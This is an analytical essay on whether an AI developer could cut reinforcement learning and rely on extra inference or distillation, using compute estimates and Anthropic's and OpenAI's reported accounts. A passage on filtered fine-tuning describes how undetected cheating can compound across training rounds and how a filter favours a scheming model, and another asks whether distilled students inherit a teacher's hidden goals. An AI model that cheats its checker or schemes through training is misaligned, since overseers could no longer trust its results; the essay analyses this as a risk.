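Toby Ord's estimate that 100 times more inference is worth 10,000 times more RL compute comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. One plots the model's AIME score against inference compute and the other against RL training compute, each over a roughly 100-fold range. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more compute. Ord found broadly consistent results when he compared o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5.

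On that estimate, a developer could cut RL compute tenfold and make up for it with about 3.2 times as much inference (the square root of ten). If a full RL run costs $1 billion, the smaller one saves $900 million. At a billion one-cent queries a day, the additional inference costs about $22 million a day and uses up the saving in six weeks. If the full run costs $10 billion, the saving lasts almost 14 months, which is longer than most models stay in use. So if RL is very expensive and its returns diminish steeply, lighter RL could be cheaper even for a popular product. This calculation applies only to cutting RL from an already large amount. The charts don't cover a model with no RL, which may never have learned to use long reasoning.

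Epoch AI doubts that RL's returns are still so poor. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it built o1 and o3, because RL was then a small fraction of total training cost. In one study of how RL scales, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, although at a far smaller scale than OpenAI's runs. If RL improved that much at OpenAI's scale, it would be about as productive as inference on Ord's measure. Offsetting a tenfold cut in RL would then take ten times as much inference, instead of 3.2 times, and the six weeks would shrink to ten days.

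The cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. This makes R larger, but developers have been spending more on everything else too. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's total spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A rising R helps the low-RL design only if it grows faster than spending on inference.

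### One score for a long attempt

RL on long tasks is expensive partly because each attempt produces so little information. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token it predicts. In outcome-based RL, it may write 100,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail. If attempts succeed with probability p, the result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when p is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Bits aren't a perfect measure of usefulness, since much of what a model learns from a page of text is trivial and the result of an attempt tells it whether its own methods work. But when attempts become a hundred times longer, a developer pays about a hundred times as much for each result.

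GRPO makes rare successes even more expensive because it trains on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and there are none when every attempt fails. With a 1% success rate and 16 attempts per problem, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and the developer pays to generate them for no benefit.

The single score also doesn't show which part of the attempt was good. Suppose one choice in a 200-step task raises the chance of overall success from 50% to 51%. To detect that difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), the developer needs about 20,000 attempts with the better choice and 20,000 with the worse one. At 500 tokens a step, that comes to 4 billion tokens. The same attempts also provide evidence about other steps, but a reliable check on the step itself could show the difference far sooner.

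This makes RL least efficient on the long, open-ended work that Carlsmith's argument suggests a low-RL developer should avoid first. But k can also be very large on such work. In the earlier 200-step example, an agent that could only retry the whole task needed about 350 runs to match the RL-trained one. With k = 350, even a $10 billion RL run pays for itself after $29 million of inference. If the agent can check every step and k is only 1.2, the same run pays for itself only after $50 billion of inference. Expensive RL therefore favours a low-RL design mainly where the agent can check its steps well.

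Tasks and graders add to the cost of RL. If a developer had to commission 10,000 training tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks would add $10 million to R. A low-RL developer might save less than this because it still needs checkers for best-of-n sampling. These may even be harder to build than RL graders, because they have to judge answers to questions that customers ask because they don't know the answer. An RL grader has to work only on training tasks, where someone can supply the right answer in advance.

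### RL as a reason to use more inference

So far RL and inference have mostly been substitutes, but they are also complements, because RL teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning. Ord attributed most of the gains in the model he studied to this longer reasoning. RL can therefore raise the cost of each query as well as the cost of training.

Later models have often been cheaper to use on tasks that earlier models could already do. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same at a low reasoning setting. Its tokens cost more, but Epoch AI calculates that the total cost fell about threefold. Customers can choose the low setting for easy questions and pay for longer reasoning on hard ones. They gain less from the longer setting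 if the model hasn't learned to reason at length.

In Gundlach and colleagues' results, the balance seems to depend on the subject. Among the best-value models, holding the cost of the test constant cut the rate of progress by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 15% on AIME. The researchers suggest that RL may have improved models' mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference. Their data don't separate RL from other improvements, so this explanation is a guess, but it counts somewhat against the idea that RL improves models only by making them write more.

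Complementarity also means that low-RL designs cannot do some tasks at all. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference could have achieved before, including many of those that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to measure the length of tasks a model can complete. No finite k exists for such tasks, so a developer could not recover the lost capability at any price, even if tokens became cheaper or the RL run was expensive.

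Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that, on tasks a model can already do with enough inference, buying more inference is often more efficient than buying more RL. It adds that Ord may have underestimated inference, because his figures mostly leave out methods such as best-of-n sampling. This suggests a design with some RL and a lot of inference is more promising than one with no RL.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the inference burden

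Ord and Epoch AI disagree mainly about how long high inference costs will last. Ord argues that as RL approaches its limits, further progress will have to come from giving models more time to think. He therefore expects compute growth to drive AI progress much less than it has so far, and the cost of each use to remain a burden. His evidence includes the rising cost of running successive models on METR's tasks.

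Epoch AI replies that each of those models was among the best when it came out, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly the same abilities became cheaper afterwards. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If an AI system can first do some job for $50,000, a tenfold annual decline would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also gives reasons why the decline might slow. Very small models may never be good general agents, however well developers distil them, and heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

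Ord and Epoch AI both have evidence for the trends they describe. Ord looks at what the newest capabilities cost, and Epoch AI looks at what the same capabilities cost later. Gundlach and colleagues measured both and found that the cost of the best results rose while the cost of any given result fell.

The pressure on a low-RL developer depends largely on whether its customers need the newest capabilities or can wait. Those who need them now pay the high prices that Ord describes, and at k = 5 a $50,000 job costs $200,000 more with the low-RL model. Two years later, under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumption, the same job would cost $500 with the RL-trained model and $2,500 with the low-RL one. A customer who had waited might not mind paying the extra $2,000 for a safer system, although a rival would still offer the job for a fifth of the price.

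## Can a slow system's ability be trained into a fast one without reinforcement learning?

A low-RL developer may not have to pay for extra inference forever. It can run its slow system on a large set of tasks, train a model to reproduce the results directly, and serve only that model. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* describes how AI companies already use large models to train cheaper ones. If distillation worked as well for a low-RL system, k would fall to about 1 without an RL run. But the most effective ways of distilling a slow system select its outputs by score, and doing that repeatedly is a form of RL.

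### What distillation costs

The simplest version has four steps:

1. The developer collects tasks, as it would for RL.
2. The slow system answers them, using as much inference compute as it needs.
3. A checker may discard the bad answers.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rest, training it to predict the answers token by token as in pretraining.

Suppose the slow system draws eight answers of 1,000 tokens to each question and a test suite picks one. Generating the answers takes 16,000 operations per parameter by the earlier operation counts, and training once on the winner takes 6,000, for a total of 22,000. GRPO would update the weights on all eight answers, for a total of 64,000. The difference in chip time could be much smaller, because both methods generate the same text. If generation runs at 1% of a chip's capacity and training at 50%, distillation saves only about 5% of the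 chip time.

Either way, collecting the data costs little compared with serving a popular product. With one-cent queries and k = 5, two million answers from the slow system cost $100,000. At a billion queries a day, serving users with the slow system costs that much about every three minutes. The developer could also reuse answers already given to users, if the users allow it.

### How much ability the copy keeps

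In the best case, the fast system keeps all of the slow system's ability. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to imitate a program that plays Hex by simulating 10,000 games before each move. After training on 400,000 positions, the network could choose moves without search, and it won 87 of 162 games against the program. Like the earlier Hex results, this may not carry over to office work.

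The best cost figures for language models come from mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the fine-tuned model reached 60% on AIME 2024. Extrapolating the trend, the lab estimates that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many, and cost roughly as much as an RL run.

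A student model trained on its teacher's answers learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no example of how to recover, and its errors compound. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student write the answers. The teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token the student chose, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of a single score for the whole answer.

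Thinking Machines Lab quotes a comparison of RL and on-policy distillation by Qwen3's developers. Qwen3 is a family of open models. Both methods started from a model already trained to copy a teacher model's answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Plain copying, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plain copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

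On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the compute. In the lab's own replication, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts, using 9 to 30 times less compute than further plain copying would have needed. The 30-fold figure includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

These savings don't carry over directly to a low-RL developer, because the teachers were trained with RL and the table omits the cost of that training. A slow low-RL system is also harder to use as a teacher. An ordinary model can score a student's tokens in a single pass, but a scaffold or best-of-n system has no readily available probability for the next token of a student's unfinished answer.

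Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested something closer to the low-RL proposal. The slow system was a 4-billion-parameter base model that answered each of 100 counting problems 192 times, with a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers. Chaudhry fine-tuned the same base model on those answers and compared the result with GRPO, which used the same problems, the same checker and an equal number of samples. These are the results on 300 new problems:

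| Model | Correct on all problems | Correct on the 100 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct answers | 65.9–69.6% | 23.3–29.7% |
| Trained with GRPO | 74.3–78.8% | 40.7–58.0% |

(The ranges cover three choices of training problems, including one for which GRPO drew more samples.) The slow system, which gave the base model 64 attempts and a perfect checker, solved 98 of the first 100 test problems. A single round of filtered copying passed on almost none of that advantage, at least when the copy gave its most likely answer. Chaudhry tuned the copying method over 27 trial runs and didn't tune GRPO at all, so poor settings probably don't explain the result. However, the experiment covers only one artificial task and one small model. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar ordering with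 a 2-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where distilling the best of 16 answers improved the model but RL improved it more.

Results for agents depend on the task. In *RLiD* (2026), a small model reached 80–86% on simulated household tasks after 11–14 GPU-hours of its own RL, and at least 99% by copying the successful runs of a stronger, RL-trained teacher. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, copying took the small model to 70.3%, below both the teacher's 74.2% and the 77.2% it reached with its own RL. Long tasks seem harder to distil in general. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about research on how the method fails, describes token-by-token feedback as surprisingly brittle over long horizons.

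### When copying becomes RL

Whether distillation counts as RL depends mainly on whether the developer copies all of a model's outputs or only those that score well.

Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest. Fine-tuning on y moves the weights along ∇log π(y). If the model copies all of its own answers, the average movement is

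Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the model learns nothing. If it copies only the correct answers, the sum runs over those alone:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇P(correct)

When a model is trained on its own answers, all of the learning comes from filtering out the wrong ones. The resulting update is the policy gradient, the same one basic RL makes with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

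Filtered copying matches RL exactly only for a small step on fresh samples. For longer training on a fixed set of answers, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that filtered copying maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, so it moves the model in roughly the same direction as RL.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early use of this method with language models. The researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on training questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the original model on it. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next batch of reasoning. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked it to reason backwards, so that it could also learn from questions it couldn't solve. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test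 of everyday knowledge, about the same as a model 30 times larger (73.0%). Each round restarts from the original weights, but this doesn't undo the earlier selection, because the training data come from the latest model. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to an RL objective.

Selection compounds quickly when best-of-N distillation is repeated. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that applying best-of-N to a best-of-N system is the same as applying best-of-N² to the original, so M rounds amount to best-of-Nᴹ. If a model answers correctly 5% of the time and learns to copy its own best-of-2 perfectly in each round, it will be correct 10% of the time after one round, 34% after three and 96% after six. The six rounds take 12 samples per training question and match best-of-64 on the original model.

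Repeated distillation gets around the limit on how far best-of-n can move a model. Ten rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to choosing the best of about a million samples, which allows a shift of 12.9 nats, but they need only 40 samples per question. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faster WIND* that repeating the process indefinitely leads to a model that no other model can beat more than half the time, according to the scorer. A developer can keep the model closer to its starting point by mixing the original model back in each round. Otherwise, as *Agent Q* (2024) notes of filtered fine-tuning, only the number of rounds limits the drift.

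Sessa and colleagues also prove that best-of-N produces exactly what RLHF would produce with a particular reward based on how an answer ranks among the model's own answers and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty weakens as N grows. They call their method an RLHF algorithm. Meta also classified filtered fine-tuning as RLHF in *Llama 2* (2023), and used no other RLHF method until the fourth version of its chat model.

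Copying a slow system can involve selection even without a separate filter. In expert iteration, the method Anthony and colleagues introduced with their Hex program, they trained a network to copy all the moves chosen by the program's search, but each move had already come out ahead in thousands of simulated games. They then used the network to guide the next search, trained it on the resulting moves, and repeated the process. They describe the whole loop as an RL algorithm. Similarly, a developer that copies every answer from a best-of-n system is copying selected answers, even if it adds no checker of its own.

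Training a model on filtered answers matters for safety because the filter also keeps cheats that the checker misses. Suppose one attempt in a thousand cheats in a way the checker never catches, while honest attempts pass 5% of the time. About 2% of the answers that pass will be cheats. A slow system that uses this checker will give users cheats at that 2% rate, but its underlying model will still cheat only once in a thousand attempts. If the developer trains the model on the answers that passed, it may start to cheat in 2% of its attempts. If its honest attempts then pass 10% of the time, cheats will make up about 17% of the next batch of passing answers. The filter would also favor a schemer, meaning a model that performs well in order to get through training.

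*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that even ordinary fine-tuning can be written as RL with an implicit reward, so mathematical resemblance to RL alone can't be what makes a method risky. For someone worried about scheming, the more useful test is whether training grades the model's own attempts and uses the grades to shape its weights. Copying human text doesn't do that, and neither does copying a scaffold's plans or a long chain of reasoning if they are copied whether or not they succeeded.

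Filtered copying and GRPO also differ in how often they select from new samples. Chaudhry tried three rounds of filtered copying, each using samples from the latest model, while GRPO used fresh samples at all 300 steps. The three rounds recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Two 2025 studies that Chaudhry cites found that filtered copying performs close to GRPO when the samples come from the current model. Filtered copying thus seems to catch up with RL largely by training on the current model's samples, as RL does.

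### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, repeatedly trains a fast model to copy a slower system and tries to do so without scoring the results. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, giving those to copies of a model, and combining the replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer in one step. In the next round, the person uses copies of the improved model and can take on harder questions.

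Each round makes the slow system more capable by dividing up the work. If every question leads to five smaller ones, six rounds approximate a tree with 15,625 calls at the bottom, which would be far too expensive to run for every user. The trained model replaces this tree with one call. Christiano and colleagues distinguish their method from expert iteration because it uses no external reward to decide which answers to keep.

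"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) tested a method that splits a question into easier ones, has the model answer those, and trains it on the combined answer. The tests used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. A hand-written program split the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that people can divide up real work this way.

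Iterated amplification may not stay free of RL either. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, developers would instead learn a reward function from the combined system and train the model to maximise it. A developer could also reintroduce selection less openly, by testing many ways of splitting a task and keeping those whose final answers pass a check. A developer who avoids both has no outside signal to correct mistakes that carry over from one round to the next. Iterated amplification is still the clearest example of how distillation could remove the recurring cost without much selection, but nobody seems to have shown that it can compete with RL on difficult work.

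### Copying a rival's RL-trained model

A developer could also skip RL by training on the outputs of a competitor's model that has been through it, which is a common practice. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists two main ways to build training data, one of which is to collect successful runs by GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.1 and train smaller models on them. Morningstar attributes the performance of Chinese open models partly to large-scale distillation of American ones. It expects distillation to let them keep up with the leading models but not overtake them.

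Distilling a rival's model saves money, since the rival pays R and the copier pays only for distillation. The safety benefit is doubtful, because the copier's model still learns from behaviour that RL selected. A student can pick up its teacher's habits even when nobody rewards them. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning through on-policy distillation with no task reward, and it maintained its performance.

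It is less clear whether a student would inherit its teacher's hidden goals. A scheming teacher would presumably behave well on most of the tasks a developer copies, and the student might learn the good behaviour without the reason behind it. On-policy distillation makes this less likely, because it trains the student to match the teacher in every situation the student gets into. Filtering the teacher's answers wouldn't help much, since a schemer's answers would pass. A developer that distrusts RL therefore has reason to distrust a model that copies an RL-trained one, though perhaps less than the RL-trained model itself.

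### The incentive to distil

For a developer already running a slow system, distillation pays off under the same formula as RL, with the cost of distillation in place of R. If distillation costs $10 million and k = 5, the extra inference costs that much every six hours for the chatbot with a billion one-cent queries a day, and every 250 days for the specialist service with 10,000 one-dollar queries a day. The developers with the largest inference bills, whose systems also reach the most people, therefore have the strongest reason to distil.

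Developers who have distilled a slow system into a fast model have a reason to do it again, because a better fast model also makes a better slow system. When Anthony and colleagues used their trained network to guide the Hex program's search, the new version beat the old one in 97% of games. The network made the search half as fast, but doubling the number of simulations in the old version instead would have won only 56%. A developer could distil the stronger system, build another slow system around the result, and continue as long as each round improves the product.

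Some projects that started with filtered copying have gone on to full RL. Meta added a standard RL algorithm to Llama 2's training after the fourth version. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, fine-tunes a model on successive batches of verified runs and then uses RL to "break through the capability plateau". Neither project was trying to avoid RL. A developer trying to avoid it could decide in advance to distil only once, or to copy outputs without grading them. It would then have to keep to that decision even as it saw from its own tests what another round would add.

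## Do developers' accounts and prices show the pressure?

Most of the dollar figures so far have been hypothetical, because the leading AI developers kept their accounts private. Anthropic became the first of them to publish its accounts in October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. Serving customers cost Anthropic much less than research did, and customers paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them. A developer with margins like these could afford a moderate inference multiplier. Its rivals could also afford to cut their prices, and OpenAI cut its prices in 2026.

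### Serving and research in Anthropic's accounts

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down Anthropic's spending based on the filing. The figures for free access and research are estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
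| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Serving took at most 27% of the compute bill in 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. This contradicts the common claim that serving dominates a developer's costs and that every new customer adds to its losses. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, made a version of that claim in October 2025. According to OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*, he reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in nine months, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion, and that the gap widened as the company grew.

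His revenue estimate was almost exactly right, and Anthropic's total compute bill for those months was even larger, at $4.38 billion. But much of it paid for research, and Sacra, a research firm, calculates that revenue has since exceeded total compute spending, by a factor of 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Epoch AI had already inferred from press reports that Anthropic spent more on training in 2025 ($4.1 billion) than on inference for customers ($2.7 billion).

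Inference may still use most of the chips if it includes all text generation. An RL run consists largely of generating text, and Anthropic's own staff and agents use Claude heavily. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Both the RL runs and this internal use count as research spending. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

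In one year, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its serving costs grew 2.3-fold. Cheaper inference must explain part of the difference, but so does a shortage of compute. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it couldn't have spent much more on serving them. Competition had not pushed prices close to the cost of serving. In early 2026, 10% more inference would have cost Anthropic about 1.5 cents per dollar of revenue, whereas Leike thought a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

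### What a low-RL design would do to these accounts

Suppose Anthropic had sold the same amount of work at the same prices in the first half of 2026, but each query had needed k times as much inference. The table leaves out any savings on RL.

| k | Serving cost | Extra cost | Revenue left after serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.38 billion | none | 85% |
| 2 | $4.76 billion | $2.38 billion | 71% |
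| 3.5 | $8.33 billion | $5.95 billion | 49% |
| 5 | $11.90 billion | $9.52 billion | 27% |
| 10 | $23.80 billion | $21.42 billion | −46% |

Serving costs would exceed revenue at any k above about 6.8. The real limit is lower because Anthropic also has to pay cloud companies such as Amazon a share of the sales made through them. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full customer payment as revenue and books the cloud companies' share under sales and marketing. Serving costs alone leave 85% of revenue, but partner fees and marketing reduce that to 66%, which a k of about 5.5 would use up. A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, serving costs would have exceeded revenue at any k above 1.14.

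A developer that did less RL would also save money on research. At k = 3.5, the extra inference costs about as much as Anthropic's entire $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. RL is only part of that, so the extra inference would cancel the savings at a k below 3.5.

| Share of the research bill spent on RL | Saving from skipping it | k at which extra inference cancels the saving |
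|---|---|---|
| 6% | $0.36 billion | 1.15 |
| 25% | $1.48 billion | 1.6 |
| 50% | $2.97 billion | 2.2 |
| 100% | $5.93 billion | 3.5 |

RL's share of Anthropic's research compute isn't public. Epoch AI finds that final training runs take only a small fraction of developers' research compute. Excluding a video model, it estimates about 12% for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, and that is roughly in line with OpenAI's share. If Anthropic is similar, and RL takes half of each final run, RL runs account for about 6% of its research bill. A low-RL developer would also skip many RL experiments, so it could save several times that. But even if it saved 50% of the bill, it would come out ahead only if k were below 2.2, near the bottom of the range in the experiments on small models.

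These thresholds are probably too high. Free users would also need the extra inference, which lowers the last figure in the table from 3.5 to about 3. Anthropic's own staff and agents would need it too, and if $1 billion of the research bill is inference for internal use, the figure falls to about 2.2.

But the accounts also weaken the objection's first premise, that a developer pays for training only once. Anthropic earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue from model versions released in the previous six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) by OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives. To keep that revenue, Anthropic has to keep training new versions, so much of its research spending recurs almost as regularly as its serving costs. To illustrate this, OnlyCFO counts half of research and development spending as a cost of revenue, which lowers the first-half margin to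 about 55.5%.

Spending on research has also grown faster than spending on serving. By the same calculation, cutting all research spending in the first half of 2025 would have paid for a k of 2.2, compared with 3.5 a year later. If RL's share of research spending stayed the same or rose, the trade-off shifted in favour of the low-RL design.

### When chips are scarce

The illustration assumes that Anthropic could have bought the extra compute. If it had only the chips it already used for serving, it would have answered 1/k as many queries with a low-RL design.

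With k = 2, a fixed stock of chips and unchanged prices, revenue would have fallen to $8.15 billion. Serving would still have cost $2.38 billion, leaving $5.77 billion. With enough extra chips, the same design would have left $11.53 billion, compared with $13.91 billion for the actual system. With k = 5 and a fixed stock of chips, only $0.88 billion would have been left. The drop in revenue would have been smaller in practice, because a developer that turns customers away can raise its prices and keep those who value the service most.

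Anthropic could also have moved chips from research to serving. At k = 2, it would have needed about 40% of the compute it used for training, research and internal work. Cutting RL would have freed some of that, but the rest would have had to come from other research.

Buying extra compute at short notice is expensive. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, $974 million, and then lost $567 million in the third. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the company attributed the reversal mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year agreements. The $5 billion was about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter. The company expects to use more short-term compute in the near term.

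A low-RL developer that needed more inference than it had planned would buy it in this more expensive market. If short-term compute cost 50% more, Anthropic would have kept 63% of its first-half revenue after serving costs at k = 2, instead of 71%.

Chips may not stay scarce. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion by November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity even if it goes unused.

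If customers don't use all of those chips, running more inference per query on the idle ones will cost little beyond electricity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described overestimating demand as a real danger. He said that a company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Overestimating demand would also make a low-RL design much cheaper to run for a while. But a developer couldn't plan on having idle chips, and could also use them for more RL.

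### OpenAI's reported accounts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but Zitron reported its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified the reporting. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

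OpenAI therefore had no operating profit to absorb a surcharge. If serving had cost half of its revenue (a hypothetical figure), k = 2 would have increased the loss by about $6.5 billion, or 31%, before any savings on RL.

Its investors accepted a loss much larger than its revenue, so a developer can survive high costs for a time. But they were betting that growth would eventually bring profits, and growth doesn't remove a surcharge on every query. A low-RL developer would have to convince investors that k would fall or that customers would pay more.

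### The price cuts of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its lower-cost models, by 80%. The company says price cuts on these models increased usage, and it has told investors that more cuts may follow, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Such a cut can quickly make a low-RL design unprofitable. Suppose serving an RL-trained model costs 15% of its price, roughly Anthropic's average. A low-RL rival with k = 5 has costs equal to 75% of that price, so it can match the price and still make money. If the RL-trained model's price then falls by 80%, its developer still covers its costs, but a rival that matched the new price would lose $2.75 for every dollar it charged. The highest k at which the rival can match the price without a loss falls from 6.7 to 1.3. Anthropic's wide margins therefore give low-RL developers only weak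 protection, because they last only until competitors decide to cut prices.

In this example, even the lower-cost developer's gross profit per query falls from 85% of the old price to 5%, so it would need 17 times as many queries to earn the same gross profit. OpenAI may have been willing to lose some profit on Luna to win customers. It may also have had much lower costs than the example assumes.

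If OpenAI kept serving the same model, little of the Luna cut can have come from new training. The rest came from some mixture of better hardware, more efficient serving and a thinner margin, but the price alone doesn't show how much each contributed. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, says that customers generally can't tell from AI prices whether a cut reflects better economics or a subsidy. In Zhu's data, the prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, so Luna's 80% cut is far larger than usual and may not be a good guide to future cuts.

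Anthropic's September releases are more informative because the company gave some explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. Anthropic attributes both savings to lower prices and improved efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. If so, its own costs per task must have fallen by about as much.

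For example, a task would be 40% cheaper if the price per token fell by 20% and the task used 25% fewer tokens. The drop in tokens would probably come from training, while a lower cost per token could come from hardware, serving software or a smaller model. Anthropic hasn't published the split between the two.

Industry trends give a rough idea of how much hardware and serving might contribute. Growth figures for agent capacity and raw computing capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* imply that each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. With the 49% annual improvement in computing performance per dollar, this implies that each dollar bought about 2.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

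| Release | Time since the previous model | Saving expected from hardware and serving | Saving claimed | Further saving needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | About 2 months | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Fable 5.1 | About 12 weeks | 20% | 25% | 6% |

By this estimate, training or a smaller model accounts for most of the Opus saving but very little of the Fable saving. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's costs fall smoothly at the industry's rate, which is unlikely over a few weeks. One large improvement in serving software could explain the whole difference for Opus.

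If the further 30% for Opus came entirely from RL, a low-RL design with k = 2 against Opus 5 would have a k of about 2.8 against Opus 5.5. If it came from better pretraining data or serving software, the low-RL developer might match it, in which case k would stay at 2.

### Flat-rate subscriptions

Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individual users can pay a fixed monthly fee. With a subscription, the developer pays for extra inference first, and the user may not notice the cost.

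Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each query to the RL-trained model costs the developer one cent. A light user who asks ten questions a day costs $3 a month to serve, and a heavy user who asks a hundred costs $30. With k = 5, the light user costs $15, which the subscription still covers, but the heavy user costs $150. If one subscriber in ten is heavy, the average cost is $5.70 with the RL-trained model, $11.40 with k = 2 and $22.80 with k = 4, so the service starts losing money somewhere between k = 2 and k = 4.

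Heavy users can already cost a developer more than they pay. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. Coding agents make the problem worse because one subscriber can keep several running all day.

Developers usually respond with usage limits. In the example, the $20 fee covers 2,000 queries a month with the RL-trained model and 400, or about 13 a day, with k = 5. Most people who ask a chatbot occasional questions would never reach that limit, so they could use a low-RL assistant at the same monthly price. A programmer would reach it within an hour and probably switch to a competitor.

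Free access is harder to sustain because free users pay no fee to cover the extra cost. Serving them cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. With k = 5, it would have cost up to $3.2 billion, so a low-RL developer would probably have to limit free use or offer free users a weaker model.

### Customers who look for something cheaper

Business customers can see what each task costs. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, reports that some organisations pulled back because of their spending on tokens. Forrester expects Anthropic to prioritise cost efficiency over new capability in its coding product in the near term.

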